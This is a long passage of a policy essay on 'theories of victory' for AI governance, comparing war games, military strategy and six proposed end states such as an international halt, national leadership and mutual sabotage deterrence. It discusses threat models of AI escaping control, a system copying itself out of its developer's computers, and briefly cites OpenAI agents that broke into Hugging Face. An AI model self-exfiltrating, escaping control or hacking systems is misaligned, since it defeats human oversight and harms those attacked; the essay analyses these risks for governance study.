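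One group discussed a world in which the United States alone controlled superintelligence. It saw possible benefits, but considered nuclear war the main risk, since an adversary might strike before the American lead grew too large. Another group considered a world in which China controlled the technology and identified no benefits. Some of its members called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The groups had different members, so part of the contrast may be due to chance. But participants said they trusted the United States as Canada's ally, and an official who shares that trust might check whether it would survive a change of government in Washington.

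CIGI recommends some measures that would help in most of its worlds, such as stronger cyber defences, and others that it calls "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. It argues that governments should start on both now because the cost is relatively modest. That is plausible for emergency planning, but less so for another of its proposals, international limits on how much of the economy AI may run. The workshop did little to test these proposals. CIGI based much of its final report on a background paper that participants had received beforehand, and no one played a government that refused to sign.

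### Why 43 games are not 43 trials

The games are not a random sample of futures, so if 30 of 43 had ended in disaster, that would not show that the real risk is about 70 percent. The same few people wrote the rules and judged the moves, and most players came from similar backgrounds.

In Intelligence Rising, several teams often reach the most advanced AI in the final turn. Each team rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. Suppose, for illustration, that a system is safe on a roll of 4 or more on a six-sided die. A single team then has a 50 percent chance of a good ending, but three teams have only a 12.5 percent chance. If the facilitator also counted a 3 as safe, the three teams' chance would rise to about 30 percent without any new evidence about AI.

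Organisers can also overrule a result they dislike. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and continued the game. The final outcome therefore mostly reflected who controlled the rules, but Van Riper's attack still exposed a weakness that a navy could investigate.

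Games are better evidence of how people reason, especially if organisers change one thing at a time. RAND could run the scenario about China's programme with thirty groups and tell half of them, chosen at random, that AGI would bring no lasting first-mover advantage. If those groups recommended much less aggressive policies, this would show that the advice depends heavily on believing in such an advantage. The games could not show whether the advantage would exist, because that depends on technology and economics.

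## What a theory of victory is, and whether "winning the AI race" is one

A theory of victory is an account of what would count as success and why a government's policies should bring it about. Officials in governments competing over AI must work this out for themselves, because no organiser will stop the competition and say who won, as happens in a war game. The term comes from military thought, where writers have disagreed about it for decades.

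### The military origin

In nineteenth-century Europe, "strategy" mostly meant bringing an army to battle on favorable terms. Lawrence Freedman's *The Meaning of Strategy, Part II* (2018) describes how the British writers John Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart widened the idea after the First World War. They argued that destroying the enemy's army was only a means to a good peace, so a general could win every battle and still fail. In 1979 the strategist Colin Gray complained that the United States had no theory of victory for nuclear war, and asked how it could choose a nuclear strategy without knowing how it wanted the war to end. Critics replied that nobody could win such a war.

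In *Theory of Victory*, Bartholomees (2008), a historian at the US Army War College, seeks a general account of what victory is. He argues that victory in a whole war is an assessment rather than a fact, because people judge it by the political situation afterwards. When the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 ended, Israel had cut off one of the two Egyptian armies that had attacked across the Suez Canal. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, could still persuade Egyptians that they had won, which later helped him make peace. Such judgements can also change. The First World War looked like a victory for Britain, France and America in 1918, but much less so once it became clear that the peace had worsened some of the underlying disputes.

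Bartholomees therefore rates a war on two scales. Achievement is how well a side carried out its strategy, and decisiveness is how far the result settled the political dispute. He keeps the word "victory" for nearly complete success and calls a lesser success a "win". The loser also has to accept the result, or the fighting may resume. Following Clausewitz, he writes an enemy's power of resistance as *R = M × W*, its means multiplied by its will. Reducing either factor can bring *R* close to zero, but he thinks will matters more because some means of resistance always remain, even if only one soldier with a knife.

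Roberts (2020), in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, uses "theory of victory" for one side's reasoning in a particular conflict. He once ran nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon, and he starts from a dictionary definition, "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy". He then reconstructs the theory he attributes to Russia and China, in which they would seize territory quickly and threaten so much harm that America's allies would abandon it and America would decide not to retake the territory. Each step depends on a belief about what somebody else will decide. American planners who understand this can try to make the belief false, for instance by placing enough troops nearby to prevent a quick seizure. Writers on AI mostly use the term in this sense.

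### Goals, plans and end states

American officers learn to describe a strategy by its ends (what they want), ways (what they will do) and means (what they will use). Roberts objects that planners can list all three without explaining why the actions would produce the result. He calls the missing explanation a "continuous thread" of thinking, a phrase he borrows from the defence analyst Frank Hoffman. If planners don't state it, nobody can test it, and it may turn out to be wishful thinking about the enemy.

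The campaign against smallpox had all of these parts. The goal was to get rid of the disease, and the end state was a world in which nobody caught it. The World Health Organization's plan in 1967 relied heavily on vaccinating at least 80 percent of people in the affected countries. The theory was that the virus lived only in humans, so it would die out once it had nobody new to infect. In crowded places it kept spreading even though most people were immune. Health workers then changed the plan, looking for each case and vaccinating the people around each patient, and the last natural infection occurred in 1977. The Rockefeller Foundation had earlier pursued a vigorous plan to eradicate yellow fever. It failed largely because its theory was wrong, since that virus also lives in monkeys.

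Hoffman prefers the term "theory of success" for national strategies, because they rarely aim to defeat an adversary. Roberts keeps "victory" for regional wars against Russia or China, whose leaders, he believes, think only one side can win. Even so, he wants a theory of victory to include a durable peace and protect the interests that both sides share. The military term has stuck in AI policy, although "theory of success" would have been the better name, because AI policy seems closer to Hoffman's case. The danger might come from a rival state, a terrorist, an accident or the AI itself, and a strategy that removed one of these threats could make another worse.

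### Adapting the idea to AI

Convergence Analysis defines a theory of victory without reference to an enemy. It thinks AI governance should aim above all at existential security, a condition in which the risk of AI causing human extinction or permanent ruin is negligible and will stay so forever, or at least until people have had time to decide what future they want. It calls such a condition an endgame, and defines a theory of victory as an endgame combined with a strategy for reaching it. Like viatopia, an endgame leaves open what people would do once they were safe.

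The group argues for thinking this way by analogy with chess. A beginner can memorise every opening trap, or can learn one standard arrangement of pieces that avoids most of them. Similarly, planners might find it easier to work towards one safe arrangement than to guard against each danger separately. They would also be less likely to reduce one danger while increasing another. For example, releasing powerful models openly might stop one company from gaining too much power, but would also help anyone who wanted to build a weapon. The analogy is a little generous, because planners have no equivalent of the thousands of games in which chess players have tried the standard openings.

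Convergence Analysis proposes five criteria for a theory of victory. The endgame should be secure for a very long time and should preserve options, so that people are not stuck with a bad or mediocre future. The strategy should be plausible and should guide action. Hoping that some unknown technical barrier stops AI would not guide action, because it gives people nothing to do. The whole theory should also be robust, which means it works in all plausible scenarios. The group expects a robust theory to consist of several conditional plans, such as one for fast progress and another for slow.

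These criteria can conflict. An institution strong enough to keep the risk negligible for a thousand years might also be strong enough to prevent anyone from changing course, which is the danger Finnveden and colleagues describe in their lock-in argument. A strategy that suits every scenario may be too vague to guide anyone. As long as nobody knows which theory is best, Convergence Analysis suggests favouring actions that help several of them, such as strengthening the organisations that govern AI.

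### Early plans for nuclear weapons

The nearest precedent is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Convergence Analysis describes two proposals from that time for making the world permanently safe. Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Teller favoured a world government, and Teller thought a patient and successful one might eventually win over the Soviet Union even if it refused to join at first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority with the sole right to make atomic bombs. Shortly after Hiroshima, he suggested that the United States could use its temporary superiority to make other countries disarm or join its alliance, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. The table applies the five criteria to both proposals.

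| Criterion | World government by agreement | American enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Good if every major power joined and stayed | Good for as long as nobody built a bomb in secret |
| Preserved options | Members could change its policies, but perhaps not leave | Other countries would depend on American restraint |
| Plausibility | Stalin would have had to accept outside control | America might have had to invade the Soviet Union |
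| Guidance | Found the government, then persuade those who stayed out | Demand disarmament before the monopoly ends |
| Robustness | Weak if one great power refused | Weak if the Soviet bomb came early |

Both proposals had a clear endgame, but plausibility was their weakest point. Einstein pointed out that no military leader believed America could force a Soviet surrender without heavy losses in a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, and that even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins. The physicist Niels Bohr tried persuasion and interested President Roosevelt in approaching the Soviet Union, but the effort failed after Bohr met Churchill.

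Both superpowers built huge arsenals and deterred each other. Einstein had thought this would inevitably lead to a war that destroyed civilisation, but so far it has not. Convergence Analysis does not count deterrence as existential security, because deterrence works only while leaders behave rationally. The absence of a nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the chance of one had been 1 percent every year since 1949, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

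AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make some strategies harder and others easier. Countries would lose more by giving up AI, because it can also cure diseases and run factories. Thieves can copy a trained model but not a warhead. On the other hand, even rivals have a reason to hold back on AI, because they fear that their own systems will escape their control, a worry no government had about its own bomb. AI might also defend people against other AI, while a nuclear weapon cannot stop one already on its way.

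### Does any lasting risk end in catastrophe?

Convergence Analysis argues that people cannot simply go on managing the risk from AI, because if an existential risk stays above a negligible level, catastrophe is all but certain given enough time. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90 percent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37 percent, and for 10,000 years it is about 1 in 22,000.

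The argument fails if the risk keeps falling fast enough. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year and falls by 2 percent of its current value each year, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 61 percent. (By the same arithmetic, the society in the lock-in argument could avoid ever settling down.) A slower fall may not be enough. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 this year, 1 in 101 next year, 1 in 102 the year after, and so on. The risk falls forever, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 900 years is about 10 percent, and over longer periods that chance shrinks towards zero.

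Convergence Analysis could reply that a risk falling by 2 percent a year eventually becomes negligible. In the example, it drops below 1 in 10,000 after about 230 years. The claim then holds, but it also follows that continual risk management can lead to existential security without anyone having to design and build a distinct endgame.

The timing of the risk matters too. With the falling risk, the total chance of catastrophe is 39 percent, and 35 points of that fall within the first century. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year is safer for about 500 years. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive and their grandchildren should prefer the constant risk, even though it is almost certain to lead to catastrophe eventually.

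The group's threshold, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is also lower than its argument suggests. If the risk is constant and the expected time is 500 years, the chance of catastrophe within a century is about 18 percent, which few people would call negligible.

### No past victories and no final state

Military writers can compare thousands of finished wars, but nobody has completed a transition to transformative AI, and even the nuclear precedent is a problem that people have survived without solving. Judgements about which AI strategies are plausible therefore rest heavily on analogy. Planners can still test parts of a theory, such as whether inspectors can detect a hidden data centre or whether a company can shut down a system that is copying itself. But they can only use games to test whether the parts would work together in a crisis among governments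 that distrust one another, and those games have the weaknesses of Intelligence Rising or RAND's exercises.

A deeper objection is that strategy may have no final state to aim at. In *Strategy: A History* (2013), Freedman argued that strategy starts from the present situation and its problems rather than from a distant goal. He compared it to a soap opera, in which the characters and their quarrels carry on, rather than a play that builds to an ending. Every success changes the situation and creates new problems. If he is right, officials who plan backwards from an endgame will keep finding that events have made their plan obsolete, and may cling to it anyway.

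Some victories last, as the eradication of smallpox has, but governments still have to guard the remaining samples of the virus and worry that somebody might make it from synthetic DNA. Planners who accept Freedman's objection still have a goal to define. A doctor treating diabetes doesn't expect to cure it, but she has a target for the patient's blood sugar and knows which readings are dangerous. AI policy could likewise aim for a condition that people have to maintain, provided they can tell whether they are maintaining it.

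### What "winning the AI race" means

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls itself a "roadmap to victory". In its opening quotation, President Trump says that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction sets out work on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, on the grounds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

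This is a goal and a plan, with the beginning of a theory, since a reader can dispute whether a large ecosystem lets a country set standards. But the introduction doesn't explain how to measure dominance, how large a lead would be enough, or why China would stop competing. The word "maintain" also means that the work never ends. The White House's online summary comes closer to describing an end state, in which America has turned its present advantage into "an enduring global alliance". The administration does, however, describe the plan as a set of near-term goals. On the scales Bartholomees uses, the plan could score well for achievement and still settle very little.

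The introduction compares the AI competition to the space race. President Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and bring him home safely before the end of the 1960s, and anyone with a television could see whether America had done it. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* points out that nobody has defined the aim of the AI competition so clearly. It also observes that after the Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up on further human exploration of space for decades. The Cold War continued for another twenty years, so even a race with an obvious winner need not produce a lasting political result.

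Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses its "tech stack", meaning its chips, data centres, models and standards. This definition is an improvement because somebody could try to measure it. They would have to decide how to count a Brazilian company that runs a Chinese model on American chips, and whether America would have lost if the share fell to 60 percent a year later. America could also reach 80 percent with systems that nobody was able to control.

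Kahl and Mitre think the United States is in at least five races with China. The countries compete to invent the best AI, to use it in defence and intelligence, to spread it through their economies and to supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both should avoid. This describes the competition better than a single race does, but it makes victory harder to define. America might invent the best models while China put more robots in factories and supplied AI to most of Africa, and Kahl and Mitre give no rule for deciding who would be ahead overall. In the safety race, unlike in the others, both countries lose if either neglects safety badly enough.

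In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race has no finish line, because military AI capabilities keep accumulating and rivals soon acquire each one. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, for example, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own four months later. In their view, one country could win permanently only by conquering the other, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it ever after, or by threatening it with annihilation. They argue that if officials have this in mind, they should tell the public.

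Arbel and Tokson's claim that knowledge leaks applies more strongly to software than to hardware. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and on skills that engineers cannot easily write down. A country might therefore keep a long lead in chips even if its lead in models did not last.

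In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen supposes that America reaches AGI a year or so before China, which then starts a crash programme, and asks what America would do next. It could sabotage the programme by hacking, bomb it, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China catches up. He suspects that advocates of racing have not chosen among these options, and that governments would drift into whichever was easiest. Russell's plan had many faults, but he did specify what America should do with its monopoly. In terms of *R = M × W*, an American success might reduce China's relative means but would probably strengthen its will.

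Some people would answer that the AGI could work out what to do. Branwen calls this unserious if the only plans it could carry out are those the government has already ruled out. He may be too dismissive, since a capable system might find something new, such as a reliable way to verify a treaty. But a plan that depends on such a discovery relies on luck, so it fails the criterion of guidance.

### The best case for seeking a lead

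Arbel and Tokson themselves think an American lead is worth having. A government may reasonably fear what a hostile rival would do with a decisive advantage, and trying to deny the rival that advantage is a limited and coherent aim. Bartholomees allows that not losing can be a form of winning for a side whose only aim is to avoid defeat. A lead can also leave time for caution. A company a year ahead can spend six months checking a dangerous model without falling behind, which a company two months ahead cannot do.

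The case becomes stronger if AI accelerates its own development. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would create a durable lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Chan and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that progress could accelerate for a while, unless a shortage of computing power prevents it. If it did accelerate, a four-month lead could amount to years of progress at the ordinary pace.

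The rival would still reach every level four months later, so the lead matters only if its holder uses the time to do something lasting, and a complete theory would specify what. For example, America might aim to stay a year ahead until China agreed to mutual inspections of data centres, which would guard both sides against a secret breakthrough. In this theory, China would agree because it could not catch up and would get access to American medicines and software in return. A critic could challenge every part of this, perhaps by arguing that China would rather steal the models. Being open to such challenges is an advantage over a call for dominance, which nobody can test in the same way.

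### The proposals to slow down

People who want to slow AI down face the same questions. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. The Decoder noted that they disagreed among themselves.

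Their request includes a condition for success, which is that the tools exist. A government could test this by asking whether it could detect a large training run that a company had agreed not to start. But the request is not a theory of victory, because the tools are a means and it does not specify when anyone should use them or what a slowdown should achieve. It fits Convergence Analysis's advice to favour actions that help several theories, since both a permanent ban and a brief delay would need ways to check compliance. This is probably also why people who disagreed could all sign it.

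In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his proposal: outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to study how to align them.

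This has a mechanism people can examine: more time allows more research on current models, which makes later models safer. It also has a test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes his definition of pacing as ensuring that companies take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", with outside evaluators to confirm it. The evaluators would have to agree on what was adequate and judge each new model afresh. Success here is a condition companies keep meeting, much as Freedman would expect. Amodei also hopes for a world with most major diseases cured and a renaissance of democracy and freedom. Safe models would not bring about that renaissance by themselves, because a dictator could also use a model that reliably did what he wanted.

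His proposal is weakest on plausibility. The Indian Express reports that he does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. His strategy therefore needs cooperation from a country it also aims to keep behind. Alberto Romero describes the first reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony, and Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", which does not explain what winning AI would be.

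At the end of September, according to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are all means to an end. An auditor can check whether a company followed its controls, but someone must first decide how much risk the controls should allow.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei regards them as a minimum, and quotes his view that people can never reduce the risks to "precisely zero" but can make them "very small". Whether a very small risk is small enough depends on how often people take it and whether it keeps falling. If each new frontier model carried a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total chance after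 200 models would be about 18 percent.

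## The main theories of victory for AI and their end states

A complete theory of victory has to describe a world in which the risks from new models stop accumulating, or accumulate too slowly to matter. Strategists have proposed at least six such worlds. Readers can compare them by asking what each world would look like, what would hold it in place, how people would get there, and how it could end or change.

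*What success looks like* (2022), an early attempt by Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, sketched six stories in which the transition goes well. In two, nobody has to solve a hard problem, because alignment proves easy or the first powerful AI happens to be safe. In three, alignment is hard but people solve it together, either by combining law with engineering, after an accident frightens them into action, or because the United States and China recognise a shared interest. In the last, one player wins the race with a project modelled on the Apollo programme.

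These stories describe how people might survive the arrival of transformative AI, but not what the world would be like afterwards. One reader of the post pointed out that extinction is clearly stable, because it can't be reversed, but was less sure what a stable success would be. The reader asked whether a single safe AGI would be enough for researchers to consider the problem solved.

The table gives short answers to the four questions for six later theories.

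| Theory | The world it aims at | What holds it in place | How people get there | How it could end or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Nobody builds AI above an agreed level | Inspectors watch chips and data centres, and governments can shut projects down | A treaty, perhaps after a serious accident | Cheating, cheaper training methods or a decision to resume |
| Leadership by one state | One country has the best AI and sets rules for the rest | Its military and technological superiority | It wins a race | Rivals attack or catch up, or insiders seize power |
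| Joint project | Several states build advanced AI together and allow no competitors | Shared control of the project | A treaty or a merger of national projects | Members leave, reach deadlock or seize the project |
| Threatened sabotage | Rival states keep their AI below a dangerous level | Each expects the others to wreck a forbidden project | States spy on and threaten one another | A hidden project, a failed attack or a war |
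| Defensive acceleration | Many developers have advanced AI, and attacks mostly fail | Defences improve faster than weapons | Companies and governments build defences first | Somebody invents a weapon that nobody can stop |
| AI Leviathan | One AI-assisted body prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI | Its own overwhelming power | The first developer, or a group of states, sets it up | Only in ways its builders allowed for |

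### An international halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios for how governments might respond to AI: a halt, an American national project, light regulation and threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher belong to the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they speak for that team rather than the whole institute. They strongly favour the halt. They think developers do not know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, and that learning how could take decades.

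One theory of victory is for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere if they later decide to. Its proponents don't expect governments to stop AI development now. Using the switch would involve up to three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as a system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. They would then pause dangerous work for months or years while they prepared something more durable. Finally, they would maintain a global moratorium for years, decades or even centuries.

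Under the moratorium, people could still use low-risk AI, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine. Governments would lift it once they had "justified confidence" that more advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher suggest that an international scientific project might then proceed cautiously, but they mostly leave what follows to be decided later, and they list "not a complete strategy" among their proposal's drawbacks. A successful halt is therefore a safe interim state, much like MacAskill's viatopia.

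The best argument for a halt is that it doesn't depend on alignment being easy or on any one government behaving well with superintelligence. Convergence Analysis quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who argues that people can still get nearly all the benefits they really want from weaker systems. They can build stronger systems later if they judge them safe, but probably cannot go back once they have.

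Verification is the hardest problem. Inspectors can start with chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. But better algorithms reduce the number needed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years and about two in ten years. A halt would slow this progress because researchers could no longer run large experiments. Barnett and Scher would also consider restricting what researchers publish. But a few programmers working on a better algorithm would still be much harder to find than a data centre.

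Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful. They cite research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Otherwise inspectors have to look at so much that they learn other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that are visible to satellites.

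Barnett and Scher are less sure that inspectors could tell dangerous work from harmless work, and their doubt seems justified. A company training a better coding model for its customers uses the same kinds of buildings and chips as one trying to automate AI research, and it may be doing both. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

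The precedents are mixed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but manufacturers could switch to substitutes, whereas a government that wants the military power of superintelligence has no obvious substitute. A halt would also have to survive changes of government. Barnett and Scher say it must be stronger than the nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States abandoned less than three years after agreeing to it.

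### Lasting leadership by one state

Supporters of national leadership think somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so a democracy should do it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he predicted that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage. In the same year, a commission that advises the American Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

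This strategy is attractive because a single well-guarded project could keep dangerous models away from terrorists and apply the same safeguards everywhere without waiting for competitors to agree. A country with a long lead could also slow down when it found a problem.

Barnett and Scher describe success as the United States turning its lead into an overwhelming advantage, stopping competing projects and perhaps making other countries join an international system under its direction. They think its ultimate goal should then be to stabilise the world and give people time to reflect on what they want. But they list as open questions what that world would look like, how it would keep the yearly risk of extinction low and how it would avoid permanent authoritarian rule. They also suggest that the project could reduce the danger by aiming at one specific strategic capability, which might not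 require a superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is self-defeating. For the sake of argument, they assume, as racers do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They then argue that a state would have to get past three dangers to win.

1. **War.** If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. It might hold back if it did not understand the threat, but then there would be no race to win. It might not know how close the project was, but secrecy on that scale is unlikely, and spies got into even the Manhattan Project. Or it might expect to win, but only if the race was so close that nobody had time to be careful.
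2. **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage requires AI to improve very quickly, since rivals would otherwise keep up. Rapid improvement is also what makes a system hardest to control, and a system that could defeat any army would be disastrous if it escaped.
3. **Concentration of power.** The few people who controlled such a system could turn it on their own country, in the kind of snap coup that Amadori and colleagues describe. A race to protect liberal democracy could therefore end it.

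Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Supporters of racing might argue that cooperation would be better but will not happen, which leaves winning as the second-best outcome. Katzke and Futerman think this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better on average by holding back if there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification might be enough to justify holding back.

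The conclusion depends heavily on the scores. A supporter of racing might score winning alone at 9, because a democracy would use its power fairly well, and a two-sided race at 5, because America would probably win it. With these scores, the situation is still a trust dilemma, but America should hold back only if it is more than 83 percent sure that China will too. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would always be better. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate how likely loss of control is, so we can't tell from their argument which scores are right.

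One of their own examples illustrates the supporter's reply. Suppose America thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government that cares only about its own survival should go ahead. Holding back is safer only if an agreement can bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, so the practical disagreement is again about verification.

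The risk of abuse of power is harder for supporters to answer, because it remains even if the race goes as they hope. They prefer American to Chinese leadership because America has checks and balances, but a small group with a decisive military advantage could ignore them. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, just as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. Working out those principles would take public debate, which a rushed, secret project would not allow.

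In 2024 Amodei proposed an entente of democracies, which both papers cite as an example of the case for racing, but by September 2026 he was calling for companies to slow down.

### A joint or coalition project

In a joint project, several states would build advanced AI together and prevent anyone from building it elsewhere. Its effect on world politics would depend mostly on whether China joined. A coalition of democracies would look to outsiders much like a single leading state, and China would have the same reason to attack it. The main difference is that the members could restrain one another. If China joined, the most important race would end, but each superpower would have to share its most dangerous technology with the other.

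The strongest argument for a joint project is that everyone who could start a race has a stake in preventing one. No member needs to fear that another will gain a decisive lead, so the project can take as long as safety requires. It can also share the benefits from the beginning, which gives poorer countries a reason to support it.

Supporters often compare a joint international superintelligence project to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and govern together. The comparison makes the project look easier than it would be. CERN publishes its results, and no government loses anything when another reads them, but a superintelligence project would have to keep its results secret from outsiders and perhaps from its own members.

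A closer precedent is the plan that the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic work, and no country could have used its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. America would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed.

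The hardest objection is therefore about who controls the project. Segal estimates that three quarters of the world's AI computing performance is in the United States, which would put America in much the same position as in 1946. If the project used American data centres, no voting rule could stop an American president from sending in troops. Engineers might be able to build chips that run a program only if several governments have approved it with digital signatures, an idea Barnett and Scher list for further research. Such chips would prevent the host country from using the system alone until somebody found a way around the signature requirement.

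The voting rule also matters. If all five members must agree before the system does anything new, none of them can misuse it alone, but any one of them can block a vaccine. If three votes are enough, three members can act against the other two.

Papers collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argue that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. One alternative they propose is a looser form of cooperation, an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. Its rules could be hard to enforce, since oil exporters in existing cartels have often pumped more than the quotas they agreed to. Somebody would also have to decide which applications counted as civilian, and the companies and armies involved could have a lot at stake in that decision.

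Another looser arrangement is Chips for Peace, which Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024. As Barnett and Scher interpret it, the United States and China would monitor each other closely and raise their AI capabilities slowly, but would still eventually develop superintelligence. Barnett and Scher find it "very unclear how this ends". It could end well only if alignment turned out to be manageable.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

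States that can't agree on a treaty might still restrain one another with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If a state tried to gain sole control of advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with a cyberattack, then with missiles if that failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in this position.

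The strongest argument for the theory is that it requires little trust. Each government only has to believe that the other would act, so they don't have to like each other or sign anything. The theory also has precedents. In 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up a plant that was making heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and around 2010 an American and Israeli computer worm wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

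Barnett and Scher think the arrangement could be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it before it succeeds. Suppose it takes China four months to notice a forbidden American project and two more to sabotage it. Deterrence works if the project needs a year. But if AI makes research ten times faster, a year's work takes about five weeks, and China would be too late. Security also has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival states to get in. The victim would also learn from each attack how to prevent the next one, so the attackers might run out of methods.

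The hardest objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that sabotage can escalate. Under nuclear deterrence, a government retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it would have to strike first, against a project that might be harmless, based on intelligence that might be wrong. Iran is an example of how sabotage can escalate. About fifteen years after the Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Escalation with China would be more dangerous because China could respond with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

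AI could also start a conflict by accident. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese government might reasonably have mistaken the attack for deliberate sabotage and retaliated.

Governments could make the arrangement safer by allowing inspections, much as the Treaty on Open Skies once let countries fly reconnaissance planes over one another's territory. They could also dismantle some data centres so that a secret project would need longer to succeed, much as Britain, America and Japan scrapped battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher observe that enough of these measures would make the arrangement resemble their off switch. They do not think that threats alone lead to a secure world, because two rivals who gave up on military dominance might still rush towards superintelligence for the money.

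### Defensive acceleration and many developers

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, coined the term "defensive acceleration" in 2023. He wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defenders and discourage those that favour attackers. If this worked, many companies and countries could have advanced AI, and nobody would need to control them all. Governments would regulate lightly and pay for defences that the market did not provide.

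Some defences work even when nobody knows what the attack will be. Good air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could stop a previously unknown airborne virus. A software company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its program before release, while an attacker has to wait for the finished product. This theory also avoids the greatest weakness of national leadership, because it does not give one government overwhelming power. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, societies would have time to build their defences as problems appeared.

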